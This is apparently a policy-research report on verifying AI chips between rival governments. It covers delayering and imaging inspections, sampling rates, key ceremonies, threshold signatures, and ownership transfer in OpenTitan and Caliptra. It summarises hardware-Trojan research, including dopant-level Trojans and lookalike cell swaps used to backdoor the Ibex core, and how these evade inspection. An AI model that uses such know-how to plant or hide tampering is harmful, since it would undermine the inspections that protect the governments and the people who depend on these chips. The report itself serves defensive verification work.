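The semiconductor industry already takes chips apart to investigate failures and settle patent disputes. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors adapt the same techniques.

1. Inspectors pick finished chips at random and remove their layers one at a time. This is known as delayering, and it destroys the chip.

2. They photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope, which can show features far too small for an ordinary microscope.

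3. They compare the photographs with the layout that both sides have approved.

4. They work out the transistors and connections from the layout and rebuild the netlist, a process called circuit extraction. They can then check this netlist against the one in the audited design.

The inspectors could instead rerun the design software and check whether it produces the same layout. However, the software may give a slightly different result each time, and a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Baker and colleagues list automatically matching a scanned layout to its hardware code as an open research problem.

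*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) says that inspectors who have no trusted reference to compare images with must rely on subjective, error-prone judgements. Two governments would probably each read an ambiguous photograph in whatever way suited them, so they would do well to agree on the approved layout as their reference before anyone opens a chip.

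### How well imaging works

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this kind of inspection on chips from four manufacturing generations. Generations are labelled in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones. Moos had designed the chips during his doctorate, so the team had both the silicon and the design files. He couldn't alter finished chips, so he secretly altered the files instead (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*). His colleagues then had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

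The logic on such a chip consists of standard cells, small ready-made circuits, with blank filler cells in the gaps. Moos made ten changes to each file. Some made it look as though the factory had replaced a filler cell with a working one, and others as though it had swapped one working cell for another. His colleagues ground and etched each chip from the back until they reached the cells, photographed them, and used software to compare each cell with the file.

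| Generation | Cells | Area imaged | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, missing three replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The 517 false alarms are few enough for people to check by hand, and dust or debris caused many of them. But the team photographed only the layer that contains the cells, so the experiment does not show whether inspectors would notice a change to the wiring above it. The H100 is also made with a much newer process than the 28 nm chip.

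A hostile factory would choose its changes more carefully than Moos, who placed his at random. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same photographs with a better method, comparing cells by the positions of the tiny vertical connections inside them. They found all 40 of the original changes. But in all four generations they found pairs of cells that do different things but look the same, or almost the same, from the back. Most were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and a cell that inverts it. The smallest generation had markedly more of these pairs.

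To show the danger, Dorschel and colleagues used such swaps to design a backdoor for Ibex, the open-source processor core inside OpenTitan. The backdoor lets a program gain powers that the processor should deny it, and inspectors using photographs like those in the 2023 study would not see it. The researchers propose that designers identify the lookalike cells in advance and leave them out, which would make the chip only slightly larger or slower. Two governments that shared a design could require this.

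The remedy works only against a factory that swaps one standard cell for another. Dorschel and colleagues studied only such swaps and concede that no practical defence exists against a factory that can do anything it likes.

### Trojans in the doping

Georg Becker and colleagues described a more troublesome change in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013). A transistor's behaviour depends on dopants, impurities that the factory implants in the silicon. By changing the dopants in a few transistors, a factory can fix part of a circuit permanently at 0 or 1 without adding a gate or moving a wire. Becker and colleagues worked out how to do this to the random-number generator in an Intel processor, so that its output would look random but an attacker could guess it. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), the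 attack changes only 4 of the 32 transistors in each of a small number of flip-flops, and the generator still passes its conventional self-test.

*CRESS* (2026), a study of attacks that rely on reverse engineering, notes that the factory would need to alter only one mask, and that ordinary electron microscopy does not reveal the change. Becker and colleagues also showed that changing the doping could make an encryption circuit leak its key through its power consumption.

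Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues reported in 2014 that inspectors could find such changes after all. They removed the layers of a test chip down to the contacts, where the wiring meets the transistors. Under an electron beam, contacts above differently doped silicon build up different amounts of charge, so some look brighter than others. *CRESS* also lists this technique, called passive voltage contrast, as the countermeasure.

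The method is expensive. *Two Countermeasures* cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer, and concludes that inspectors could find these Trojans in theory, but that doing so in a large modern chip would be extremely difficult. Dorschel and colleagues also expect dopant-sensitive images of uniform quality across a whole chip to be costly. *Trojan Awakener* (2021) proposes using a laser instead to image the state of the circuits and find dormant Trojans.

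Sugawara's result refutes the claim that doping Trojans are undetectable. A joint audit, though, would require inspectors to look for them everywhere that matters. That may be practical on a small security processor, but it seems unlikely to be on an entire AI chip.

### How many chips to open

Since delayering destroys chips, inspectors can open only a sample. Suppose a batch contains n altered chips and inspectors select each chip independently with probability p. Each altered chip is missed with probability 1 − p, so all n are missed with probability (1 − p)^n. Inspectors therefore select at least one altered chip with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

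Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about 1 device in 1,000. If a batch contains 1,000 altered chips, the chance of selecting at least one is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 per cent. (They give the right figure, but their footnote wrongly describes the formula as the chance of selecting none.) With only 10 altered chips, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

| Altered chips | Chance of selecting at least one at 1 in 1,000 | Share of the batch needed for a 95% chance |
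|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 26% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |

Whether sampling is good enough depends on how many altered chips a cheating state needs. Aarne and Petrie think a state would have to compromise a large number of devices to evade rules on developing AI, but might need only one to steal a powerful model. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against false reports that a huge training run followed the rules, but it offers poor protection against model theft.

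The stage at which tampering happens also matters. A change to a mask appears in every chip the factory prints with it, so even a small sample would probably include an altered chip. If only ten chips in a large batch are altered, someone more likely swapped them after printing, during packaging or transport. Guards and seals would do more to stop this than a higher sampling rate.

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise an altered chip when they open one. If all the altered chips contain the same Trojan, a method that cannot reveal it in one chip will not reveal it in the others. If the inspectors think there is an even chance that their microscopes would show the Trojan, the chance of detecting at least one of 1,000 altered chips drops from 63 to 32 per cent. It would be only 50 per cent even if they opened the entire batch.

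Still, a 63 per cent chance of exposure may put off a government with much to lose. If it tried the same thing with five separate batches, inspectors' chance of selecting at least one altered chip would rise above 99 per cent. Ansari argues that hardware for verification should meet the standard of international nuclear inspections, which aim to reveal tampering without promising to make it impossible.

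### Supervising production

Sampling can be less thorough if both sides have watched the chips being made. Aarne and Petrie describe how this might work for guarantee processors. Inspectors from each bloc would be in the factory at all times, along with cameras, and staff would be checked for links to intelligence agencies. The machines might be locked to the approved design, so that making a different chip would require authorisation from an international body. Somebody other than the manufacturer would test every processor, and chips would travel between sites in tamper-evident packaging.

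The organisers would also send chips from each production line to randomly chosen test sites, and give each customer a random selection of the finished devices. This helps most against a Prover that wants altered chips in its own data centres, because it could not arrange to receive a particular batch. It helps less against a state that hopes to spy on its rival, since some of the altered chips would probably reach the rival anyway.

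Supervision should begin before manufacturing starts. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) finds that the risk of a Trojan is higher in the early stages of design and manufacturing. Making the chips in a friendly country offers limited protection. "There are spies, and there are ways to leverage people," a researcher named Hicks told Semiconductor Engineering in a discussion of factories in the United States. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) describes records the industry is developing of where a chip came from and how it was made. These could help inspectors follow chips between sites, but a rival would have little reason to trust records that only the manufacturer had kept.

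*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) surveys threats and countermeasures from design to manufacture and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites this finding for the case of a highly capable adversary. It mentions malicious circuit blocks from outside suppliers, doping Trojans and the substitution of chips during packaging, and notes that no update can repair these once the chip is in use. It concludes that it is better to do without a jointly trusted processor.

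Ilhan and colleagues are more hopeful. They recommend that neutral third parties carry out several overlapping checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. The attacks that Cankaya and colleagues list do need different defences. Design review offers the best chance of finding a malicious block, dopant-sensitive imaging can reveal a doping Trojan, and supervised packaging makes substitution harder. But a state would have to defeat only the check that applied to its chosen attack, so the overlap helps only where two checks can catch the same attack.

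Governments could make inspection easier by choosing an older manufacturing process for the guarantee processor. Puschner and colleagues found every change on their 40, 65 and 90 nm chips, and Dorschel and colleagues found fewer lookalike cells in the older generations. But an older processor would presumably slow the system more than a newer one in designs where the guarantee processor handles all the data that enters and leaves the AI chip. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much handling all that data would slow the system.

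### Cost, trade secrets and boot code

Inspecting a complete H100 with the equipment used in the 2023 study would be impractically slow. The team needed 36 hours to photograph 0.96 square millimetres of its 28 nm chip. At that rate, one microscope would take about three and a half years to photograph a single layer of the 814-square-millimetre H100. The finest features would also need higher magnification, and modern chips can have up to 100 layers.

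Baker and colleagues reply that inspectors could divide the work by preparing a separate copy of the chip for each layer, photographing many samples at once, and using microscopes with many electron beams. Preparing a separate copy for each layer could use up 100 chips for one complete set of images, or $3 million at roughly $30,000 per H100. Inspectors could save far more by photographing only the security block, but they might miss a circuit elsewhere that bypasses it. A separate guarantee processor avoids much of this problem because it is small enough for inspectors to examine in full.

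Chipmakers would also object to disclosing their trade secrets to a rival state. Baker and colleagues answer that customers might reward a company for proving its products secure, and that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip technology, though the second point is unlikely to reassure NVIDIA. Another suggestion is to let inspectors check a secret design on a computer that reveals only the result, but both sides would first have to trust that computer. A better answer is to disclose less by making the guarantee processor an open design in its own package, so that the AI chip beside it can stay secret. Puschner and colleagues published their images with reduced design files, which other researchers then used to repeat the comparison.

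Boot code is a harder problem because it is the first code to run on a chip. It measures the software that follows, but no earlier code measures it, so a malicious version could report the hash of the approved one. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a similar trick in 1984. A compiler, the program that turns source code into software, could insert a backdoor into other programs and into new copies of itself while its own source code looked clean.

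Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors delayer the memory that holds the boot code and read it directly, ideally only for the first stage. A joint design should specify that the bits of this read-only memory be stored as a pattern of contacts, which is visible, rather than as differences in doping. Each government could then compile the published source code with its own tools and compare the result with the bits read from the chip. They would need to do this before mass production, because nobody can update this code once the chip exists. Even if the code matched perfectly, they would not know whether someone had kept a copy of the chip's secret keys.

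## Generating root keys in a multinational ceremony

Copying a key leaves no mark on the original, so inspectors who take a chip apart cannot tell who else has its keys. Governments that wanted to share a root of trust would therefore have to control how its keys were made.

The three kinds of secret that matter are the root signing key at the top of the certificate chain, the firmware-signing keys, and the device secret that each chip uses to derive the keys for signing its reports.

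| Secret | Number | What someone with a copy could do | Can two states create it jointly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root signing key | One | Certify fake devices | Yes |
| Firmware-signing keys | A few | Approve doctored firmware | Yes |
| Device secret | One per chip | Imitate that chip | Only with changes to the chip |

A key ceremony is a scripted and witnessed procedure for making or using a root key. Officials can create a few keys this way, but they cannot hold a ceremony for each of 100,000 chips.

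### The internet's root key

The best-known ceremony protects the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Since 2010, digital signatures have let computers check that nobody has altered the root zone, which holds the entries at the top of this system. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* describes the root key signing key (KSK) as the trust anchor for these signatures. Computers that look up names store the key's public half. IANA coordinates the internet's names and numbers, and ICANN, a Californian non-profit, runs it through a subsidiary, PTI. Verisign, an American company, maintains the root zone.

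The private key is kept in hardware security modules, sealed devices that produce signatures without revealing the key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2024) allows the key to leave a module only for distribution and backup. The modules are at two sites, in Virginia and California, each with seven crypto officers. Under the policy's 2025 edition, three of the seven must take part to activate a module, and none may be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Seven other people, the recovery key share holders, keep smart cards that can decrypt a backup after a catastrophe. The original design required five of those cards.

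IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) also provides for an administrator, safe controllers and several kinds of witness. A typical ceremony goes as follows.

1. Staff take the equipment out of the safes. The witnesses check that the serial numbers on the tamper-evident bags match those from the previous ceremony.
2. At least three crypto officers unlock their deposit boxes and take out the smart cards that activate the module.
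3. The administrator loads a request from Verisign onto a laptop with no network connection. A Verisign representative reads out the request's hash, and everyone compares it with the one on the screen.
4. The module signs the keys that Verisign will use to sign the root zone for the next three months.
5. Staff seal the equipment in new bags. IANA publishes the annotated script, the logs and a video.

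According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, the ceremonies usually take place four times a year. IANA's *Policies and Procedures* lists a separate audit policy meant to keep every use of the private key traceable.

The organisers have also replaced the root key. They generated a successor in April 2023 but abandoned it because, according to ICANN, upgrading to new hardware security modules required a new key. They generated that key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. Before the switch, ICANN reported that more than 95 per cent of reporting resolvers, the computers that look up names, had recognised the new key. It began signing on 11 October 2026. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), ICANN announced four days later that the change had gone as planned, although it was assessing reports of problems with some systems. IANA plans to revoke the old key in January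 2027.

Almost two and a half years passed between making the key and using it, though it was deliberately kept on standby for much of that time. DNS software can receive a new root key over the network, but OpenTitan's first firmware-checking keys are in write-once memory, so governments would have to install any spare keys before the chips left the factory.

### How multinational the ceremony is

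IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 active crypto officers and share holders in 17 countries. Three are in the United States and one, Jiankang Yao, is in China. Yao holds a recovery card, so he has no part in ordinary signing. Dmitry Burkov of Russia was a crypto officer at the California site until 2023, when someone from Germany replaced him. These are countries of residence, because IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* provides for publishing residence, not nationality. The representatives are unpaid volunteers who do not act for governments. IANA selects them after a background check by ICANN.

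An American institution runs the ceremonies. In 2010, ICANN ran the signing "on behalf of the U.S. Department of Commerce", according to DNSSEC Deployment's *Root zone KSK practice statement issued* (2010). The department gave up its supervisory role in 2016, but ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) requires the operator to be wholly American-owned and to keep its primary operations and systems, along with at least two backup sites, in the United States. Moving one of the two ceremony sites to Singapore or Switzerland would therefore require a change to the contract.

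*Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, one of the options on which the American government consulted in 2008, would have divided the key among separate operators, with a fixed number of them needed to use it. The system that went into service instead keeps whole copies of the key in modules in the United States.

The officers' control over those modules is also weaker than the three-of-seven rule suggests. They take home the keys to their deposit boxes, but the smart cards inside stay in the building. When a safe lock jammed in February 2020, ICANN had a locksmith drill it open. During the pandemic that April, officers mailed their box keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video while the staff signed nine months' worth of keys. ICANN did all this openly and for good reasons, but a government that controlled the building could presumably force the safes open too. Foreign witnesses would therefore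 be more likely to expose a seizure than to prevent it.

Two rival states could put one site in each country. They would do better to divide the key than to store the whole key in a module at each site, where the host could seize it.

### Dividing a key

Adi Shamir published the standard method of secret sharing in 1979. A dealer chooses a random polynomial of degree *k* − 1 (a straight line when *k* is 2) whose value at zero is the secret, and gives each of *n* holders a different point on it. Any *k* points determine the polynomial and therefore the secret, but *k* − 1 points reveal nothing about it.

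In a small example, the secret is 7 and the line is f(x) = 7 + 3x, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by 11. The United States receives f(1) = 10. China receives f(2) = 13, which becomes 2, and a neutral country receives f(3) = 16, which becomes 5. If the United States and China compare shares, they find a slope of 2 − 10 = −8, which is the same as 3 in this arithmetic. Subtracting the slope from f(1) gives them the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. On its own, the United States knows only that the line passes through 10 when x is 1. Exactly one such line exists for each possible secret from 0 to 10, so its share does not narrow down the answer. Real systems replace 11 with a prime number of nearly 80 digits.

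The weakness is the dealer, who knows the whole secret. Distributed key generation removes the dealer by having each party choose a line. Each party sends each of the others one point on its line, then adds up the points it holds.

| Party | Its secret line | Point for the US | Point for China | Point for the neutral country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 + 2x | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| China | 9 + 5x | 3 | 8 | 2 |
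| Neutral country | 5 + 7x | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Sum | 7 + 3x | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The three now hold the same shares as before, but no dealer chose the key, 7, and nobody has calculated it, so the whole key has never existed in one place.

A party could cheat by sending points that do not lie on a single line. To prevent this, each party multiplies the two numbers that define its line by an agreed point on an elliptic curve and publishes the results. The other parties can use these results to check the points they received. They can't work out the numbers from them, for the same reason that nobody could work out *d* in Dual_EC_DRBG. They can also add up the published results for the constants (4, 9 and 5 in the example) to get the public key. The parties should publish hashes of their contributions before anyone reveals a contribution. Otherwise, whoever goes last can choose a contribution that influences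 the final key.

Reassembling the key to sign something would undo all this. With a threshold signature, any *k* holders can sign together without reassembling it. In the example, the key equals twice the American share minus the Chinese share: 20 − 2 = 18, which becomes 7. To make a Schnorr signature, a signer multiplies the key by a number that depends on the message and adds a random number used only once. Because these steps are only multiplication and addition, each country can do its part with its own share, and the parts add up to an ordinary signature. A chip checks it against a single public key, as it would if one country had signed alone. FROST, which Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published in 2020, is a practical protocol of this kind.

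Some other signature schemes are harder to divide among states. ECDSA, a common choice in security chips, has threshold versions, but they are more complicated. Hash-based signatures, which OpenTitan supports as protection against future quantum computers, lack the arithmetic that makes signing easy to divide. States that wanted to use hash-based signatures could each sign separately and have the chip check every signature. How many states should have to sign is mainly a political question.

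### The Zcash ceremonies

Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide payment details, faced a similar problem before its launch in 2016. Its cryptography needed public parameters calculated from a secret number, and anyone who learned that number could counterfeit coins undetected. Six people in different places each contributed a secret and then destroyed it. An attacker would have needed all six secrets, so one honest participant was enough to protect the system.

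A second ceremony, for an upgrade in 2018, let many more people take part. Each participant in turn altered the parameters using a new secret number, published the result with a proof that they had done it correctly, and destroyed the number. The first phase had 87 participants. Two of them flew in a small aircraft with a Geiger counter and debris from Chernobyl, and used the radioactivity to generate random numbers.

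This guarantee is stronger than the DNS ceremony's, but it suits a secret that nobody will need again. A signing key must stay usable, so its holders must keep their shares, and any *k* of them can misuse it. Requiring every state to sign would restore the protection that one honest participant provides, but any state could then block a signature by refusing to take part.

The Zcash method would suit public constants better. If several rival governments had created the points in Dual_EC_DRBG by each multiplying the starting point by a secret number and then destroying that number, nobody could have known *d* unless all of them had colluded.

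However, a faulty procedure can make a ceremony insecure even if every participant is honest. In 2018 a Zcash cryptographer discovered that the method used in 2016 had produced extra values that would let anyone who obtained them counterfeit coins. The method would have produced these values even if all six participants had followed their instructions perfectly.

### What witnesses cannot see

Observers at a ceremony can see a module produce a public key but cannot tell whether the numbers used to generate it were truly random. In 2017 researchers found that officially certified security chips from Infineon, a German manufacturer, had been generating weak keys for years. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards as a result. The flaw was apparently accidental and left a recognisable pattern in the public keys, but a deliberate weakness might not leave one.

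The usual remedy is for each side to contribute a random number. If the module combines an American number with a Chinese one, the result is unpredictable as long as at least one of the numbers is and neither side chose its number after seeing the other's. But both sides have to trust the module to use the numbers it received. Distributed key generation avoids this problem because each state can generate its share of the key in its own module, built by its own suppliers. If the Chinese module's output is secretly predictable, the key is still safe as long as the American share remains secret and the rules require both states to sign.

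Witnesses also can't establish that nobody kept a copy. IANA destroys old modules at its ceremonies, most recently in August 2026, and plans to delete the old root key in April 2027, but an earlier copy could survive elsewhere. If the states have divided the key, each can at least protect its own share without trusting the other's promises. They can also refresh the shares periodically by adding a new random line through the origin. In the example, adding 4x gives 7 + 7x, which has the same secret but different shares. A thief who stole one share before the refresh and another afterwards could not combine them, but refreshing does not help if the thief already had enough shares to recover the key.

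Finally, a perfect ceremony doesn't ensure that the chips carry the agreed key. Once the factory had written the public key into the write-once memory, inspectors could read it from sampled chips along with the boot code. They would still have to look for hidden circuits that accept a second key. The limits of sampling and imaging apply here as they do to the rest of the chip.

### Secrets inside each chip

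Device secrets are the hardest problem because the factory needs one for every chip. A Prover with a copy of a chip's secret could make another machine sign clean reports as that chip, and a Verifier with a copy could fabricate evidence of a violation.

OpenTitan's design suggests a way for both to contribute. According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, the chip starts with the root key from its silicon creator (the party that makes the chip and gives it its first keys). A one-way function mixes this with other inputs, including a secret built into the circuits and a hash of the boot code. Later stages mix in a second secret from the factory, then a third that the chip receives when it passes to its buyer. Reproducing a late-stage key would require all the secrets that went into it.

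Two governments could supply one secret each, but the key that proves a chip is genuine comes from the first stage, before the chip mixes in the second and third secrets. The root key is the only secret input at that stage that differs from chip to chip. The secret in the circuits is the same throughout a production version, and inspectors who delayered a chip might be able to read it. A shared design would therefore have to mix a number from each government inside the chip at the start, with each government using its own equipment to deliver its number.

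The governments could test whether chips used both numbers. Each chip would first publish its public key. The governments would then choose some chips at random, reveal the numbers they had given those chips, and calculate what the public keys should have been. A chip that had ignored one of the numbers would almost certainly fail. The governments would have to scrap the chips they tested, as they do when they delayer chips. The test would not show whether a chip had leaked its secret through a hidden circuit.

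### When a participant wants the ceremony to fail

Participants in the DNS ceremony broadly want it to succeed. A false signature on the root zone would harm American internet users as well as foreign ones, and outsiders would have a good chance of spotting it because the zone is public. Rivals in an AI agreement, by contrast, might gain from corrupting the result. Baker and colleagues aim to design verification that works against states "determined to conceal non-compliance", and such a state might send its best engineers to the ceremony to look for a way to cheat.

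A quorum of three out of seven officers protects the DNS key if the seven decide independently. Seven officials from the same government will probably follow the same order, so a treaty's quorum would have to count governments rather than people. A government that sabotages ceremonies by staying away would also be harder to deal with than an absent officer. IANA can replace an officer who attends no ceremony for a year, but nobody could replace China in an agreement between China and the United States.

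Misuse would also be less visible than on the internet, because a state could show a forged device certificate only to its rival's inspectors. The two sides could reduce this risk by recording every chip's public key in a joint register as the chip left the factory and rejecting any chip whose key was not listed.

Rival governments might not need a joint root key to certify devices. Each state could hold its own ceremony, on its own soil and with its own modules, and sign the public key of every chip that its inspectors had seen in the factory. An American Verifier would then rely on the American signature, and a Chinese Verifier on the Chinese one. This seems better for two rivals than imitating the DNS ceremony, because neither would have to trust how the other generated its keys. Both would still depend on the same device secret, and neither signature could show that the secret existed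 only inside the chip.

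## Transferring ownership of the root of trust to the buyer

Buyers who distrust a chip's maker might replace the maker's code-signing keys with their own. The chip would then reject any firmware the buyer hadn't signed, even the maker's. NVIDIA doesn't permit this on the H100, but OpenTitan's engineers have designed a procedure for it. Their draft's stated aim is to let owners move chips from one set of keys to another without "assistance (or interference)" from the manufacturer. The engineers had in mind companies that resell used equipment or pass it between departments, but a government that feared a foreign chipmaker would want the same thing.

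### How a transfer works

In OpenTitan's terms, the silicon owner is the party whose code the chip runs after the silicon creator's start-up code finishes. The owner has four kinds of key, and the chip stores the public half of each in a record called the owner configuration.

| Key | What it signs |
|---|---|
| Owner key | The owner configuration, which lists the other keys |
| Unlock key | The command that opens the chip to a new configuration |
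| Activate key | The command that completes a transfer |
| Application key | The owner's firmware |

Separate keys let the owner protect each one differently. The owner might keep the owner key offline and require several people to approve its use, but keep the activate key on a connected computer.

A chip in normal use is locked and accepts no new configuration. An unlock command can allow the current owner to update the configuration, one named buyer to take ownership (an endorsed transfer) or anyone to take ownership (an open transfer).

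1. The seller reads a 64-bit nonce from the chip. It signs an unlock command containing the nonce, the chip's identification number and the buyer's public key. The chip restarts, checks the signature and stores a hash of the buyer's key. From then on it will accept a configuration only from that buyer.

2. The seller delivers the chip.

3. The buyer signs its own configuration with its owner key and writes it to a spare page of memory. The chip restarts and checks it, but keeps the old configuration as well.

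4. The buyer signs its firmware with its application key, loads it into the spare half of the chip's flash memory and restarts the chip again. If the signature is good, the chip runs the new firmware. If not, it falls back on the previous owner's firmware and the buyer can try again.

5. Once the new firmware works, the buyer signs an activate command. The chip restarts, replaces the old configuration with the new one, erases the previous owner's firmware and locks itself.

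The chip generates a new nonce after every successful command, so nobody can record an unlock command and reuse it. The identification number prevents anyone from using the command on a different chip.

An open transfer skips the buyer's key in step 1. This is convenient for resale but risky for a chip that crosses a border, because anyone who intercepted the shipment could claim the chip first. In an endorsed transfer, the interceptor would also need the buyer's private key.

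Owners can also restrict their own unlock key. In one setting, the key can unlock the chip only for an update by the same owner. In another, it can't unlock the chip at all, and the chip accepts only configurations that carry the same owner's signature and a higher version number.

### What the silicon creator keeps

The buyer's keys cover the firmware from the owner's first bootloader onwards. Everything earlier stays with the silicon creator, and no transfer can change who that is. According to OpenTitan, a new owner therefore has to trust only the creator and not any previous owner. That helps someone buying a used chip, but not a government whose main worry is the creator. The creator may also be several organisations. In OpenTitan's security model, that role includes the designer, the factory, the packaging company and whoever installs the first keys.

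The creator keeps five things, which leave different fears open.

| What the creator keeps | False reports | Leaks | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signing key for the ROM extension | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Creator identity and its certificate | Yes | No | Only if chips must pass attestation to run |
| Root secret, if the creator has a copy | Yes | Only if it also learns a later secret | No |
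| Recovery of a chip without an owner | No | No | Yes, by refusing to repair it |

A backdoor in the boot ROM, the unchangeable code that the chip runs first, could defeat every later check, but the two sides could look for one before the chip is made.

The signing key for the ROM extension is a bigger problem. The extension is the second piece of code to run. It checks the owner's signature, sets up the owner's keys and carries out transfers. The creator can issue new versions of it for the life of the chip, and a malicious version could run unsigned code or copy secrets.

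A malicious extension could probably also permanently disable the chip by marking every creator key as revoked, because the boot ROM would then refuse to run any extension. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes a record of which creator keys are valid. This record stays writable so that the creator can revoke a compromised key in the field, and the extension has to stop the owner's code from writing to it.

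However, the creator would first have to get the malicious version onto the chip. After a transfer, the owner manages software updates and could refuse new extensions, but it would then miss genuine fixes. Earlier code also measures the extension and mixes the result into the chip's later keys, so a changed extension produces different certificates. The remaining danger is mostly a hidden flaw in a version both sides have already accepted.

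Whoever controls the certificates for the creator identity, the key that proves a chip is genuine, can certify fakes or revoke real chips. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* lets the owner issue its own certificate for the chip after taking ownership, so its routine checks no longer depend on the creator's certificates. But at delivery, the buyer still needs the creator's certificate, or a register it trusts, to know the chip is genuine.

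Copies of the root secret may also exist. OpenTitan allows the chip to generate its secrets internally, so that they never leave it, or a factory machine to generate and inject them. The machine is much faster, but whoever runs it could keep copies. The owner's own keys are safer, because the chip mixes in a new random number at transfer. But the creator's extension generates that number and, according to OpenTitan's key documentation, hides it from the owner's software, so the owner can't easily check that it was random.

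Finally, a chip can end up without an owner and unable to accept one. OpenTitan's draft calls this "a nearly-fatal error state" that only the creator of that product version can repair. The draft describes no command for the creator to put a locked chip into this state. The risk for a Chinese buyer is that a chip enters it by accident and American export rules forbid the creator to help.

There may be a sixth power. OpenTitan's provisioning documents list a token that unlocks chips returned to the factory, and in the returned state the boot ROM also accepts the creator's test and development keys. But the chip's root key depends partly on this state, so an unlocked chip could not sign reports with its usual identity.

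### Two signatures in Caliptra

Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, gives the buyer a veto over new firmware, but not sole control. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that maintains Caliptra, requires both the vendor and the owner to sign the firmware. If an American company made the chip and a Chinese company owned it, neither could install new firmware, even to repair a flaw, without the other's signature.

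The veto can be bypassed unless the buyer fixes its key in the hardware. By default, Caliptra takes the owner's public key from the firmware image when the machine starts. Someone could supply an image with a different owner key and a matching signature, and the chip would run it as long as the vendor had signed it too. The chip reports which owner key it used, so a careful owner would notice afterwards. The chip can block such firmware only if its designers have provided fuses for a hash of the owner's key.

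Caliptra also partly protects owners against the theft of factory secrets. The vendor certifies each chip's original identity, but the owner can burn its own random numbers into fuses, and the chip combines them with the factory secret to make a second identity. A thief who copied only the factory secret can't derive the second identity. The Open Compute Project, the industry body where Caliptra began, advises operators worried about such theft to base their own certificates on the second identity.

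Rival governments could adapt this feature. The chip has room for 32 bytes of random numbers, so each government could burn in 16 bytes with its own equipment. To imitate the chip, someone would then need the factory secret and both governments' numbers. The scheme is most vulnerable during enrolment, when the original identity is used to certify the new one. A thief with the factory secret could certify a false identity then, so inspectors from both sides would have to enrol each chip with it physically in front of them.

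A newer specification would let owners install and remove signing keys without burning them into fuses. Hillier and Zhang, two NVIDIA engineers, wrote it for the Open Compute Project, and CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* says that Caliptra's developers are implementing it. The owner installs one public key to check firmware and can lock that key with a second one. If the vendor also signs the firmware, the owner adds a signature to the vendor's.

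The specification includes a vendor override: with the vendor's signature, a locked chip erases the owner's keys and returns to a state in which it checks only the vendor's. It exists because owners lose keys and send broken machines back for repair. Hillier and Zhang allow vendors to let an owner disable the override, but vendors need not offer this choice. If an owner disables it and then loses its key, the chip becomes useless. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, an alternative to the draft protocol, is stricter because the creator can approve a new owner for an unlocked chip but can't unlock a locked one. A government would prefer OpenTitan's rule or a disabled override.

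### What buyers can re-key today

NVIDIA also controls the keys in products other than its GPUs. In GB200 switch systems, NVIDIA supplies the certificate chain for every identity key, and each chain ends in an NVIDIA certificate authority. Secured versions of BlueField, its network processor, have the hash of NVIDIA's signing key in their fuses. Hillier and Zhang's specification shows that NVIDIA's engineers know how to give buyers more control, but it doesn't commit the company to offer it on its GPUs.

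AMD gives buyers some control over its server processors, which are not AI accelerators. A server manufacturer can burn the hash of its own key into an EPYC processor, which then starts only with firmware that the manufacturer has signed. This permanently ties the processor to that manufacturer, and AMD still signs the code for the chip's internal security processor. CHIPS Alliance lists AMD's server chips as committed adopters of Caliptra, which would add an owner's signature to the vendor's. It also lists the chips that Google and Microsoft design for their own clouds, but each of those companies is both the vendor and the owner of its chips.

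A buyer of a leading American AI chip therefore can't take ownership of its root of trust in the way OpenTitan's draft describes. A separate guarantee processor based on OpenTitan could allow this sooner, because the AI chip's maker would not have to redesign its own start-up system.

### Hygon

A country can also obtain a foreign design and become the creator. In 2016 AMD agreed to license its processor technology to joint ventures with a Chinese partner for $293 million. Hygon, the company that came out of the deal, introduced server processors in 2018 that closely resembled AMD's first-generation EPYC processors.

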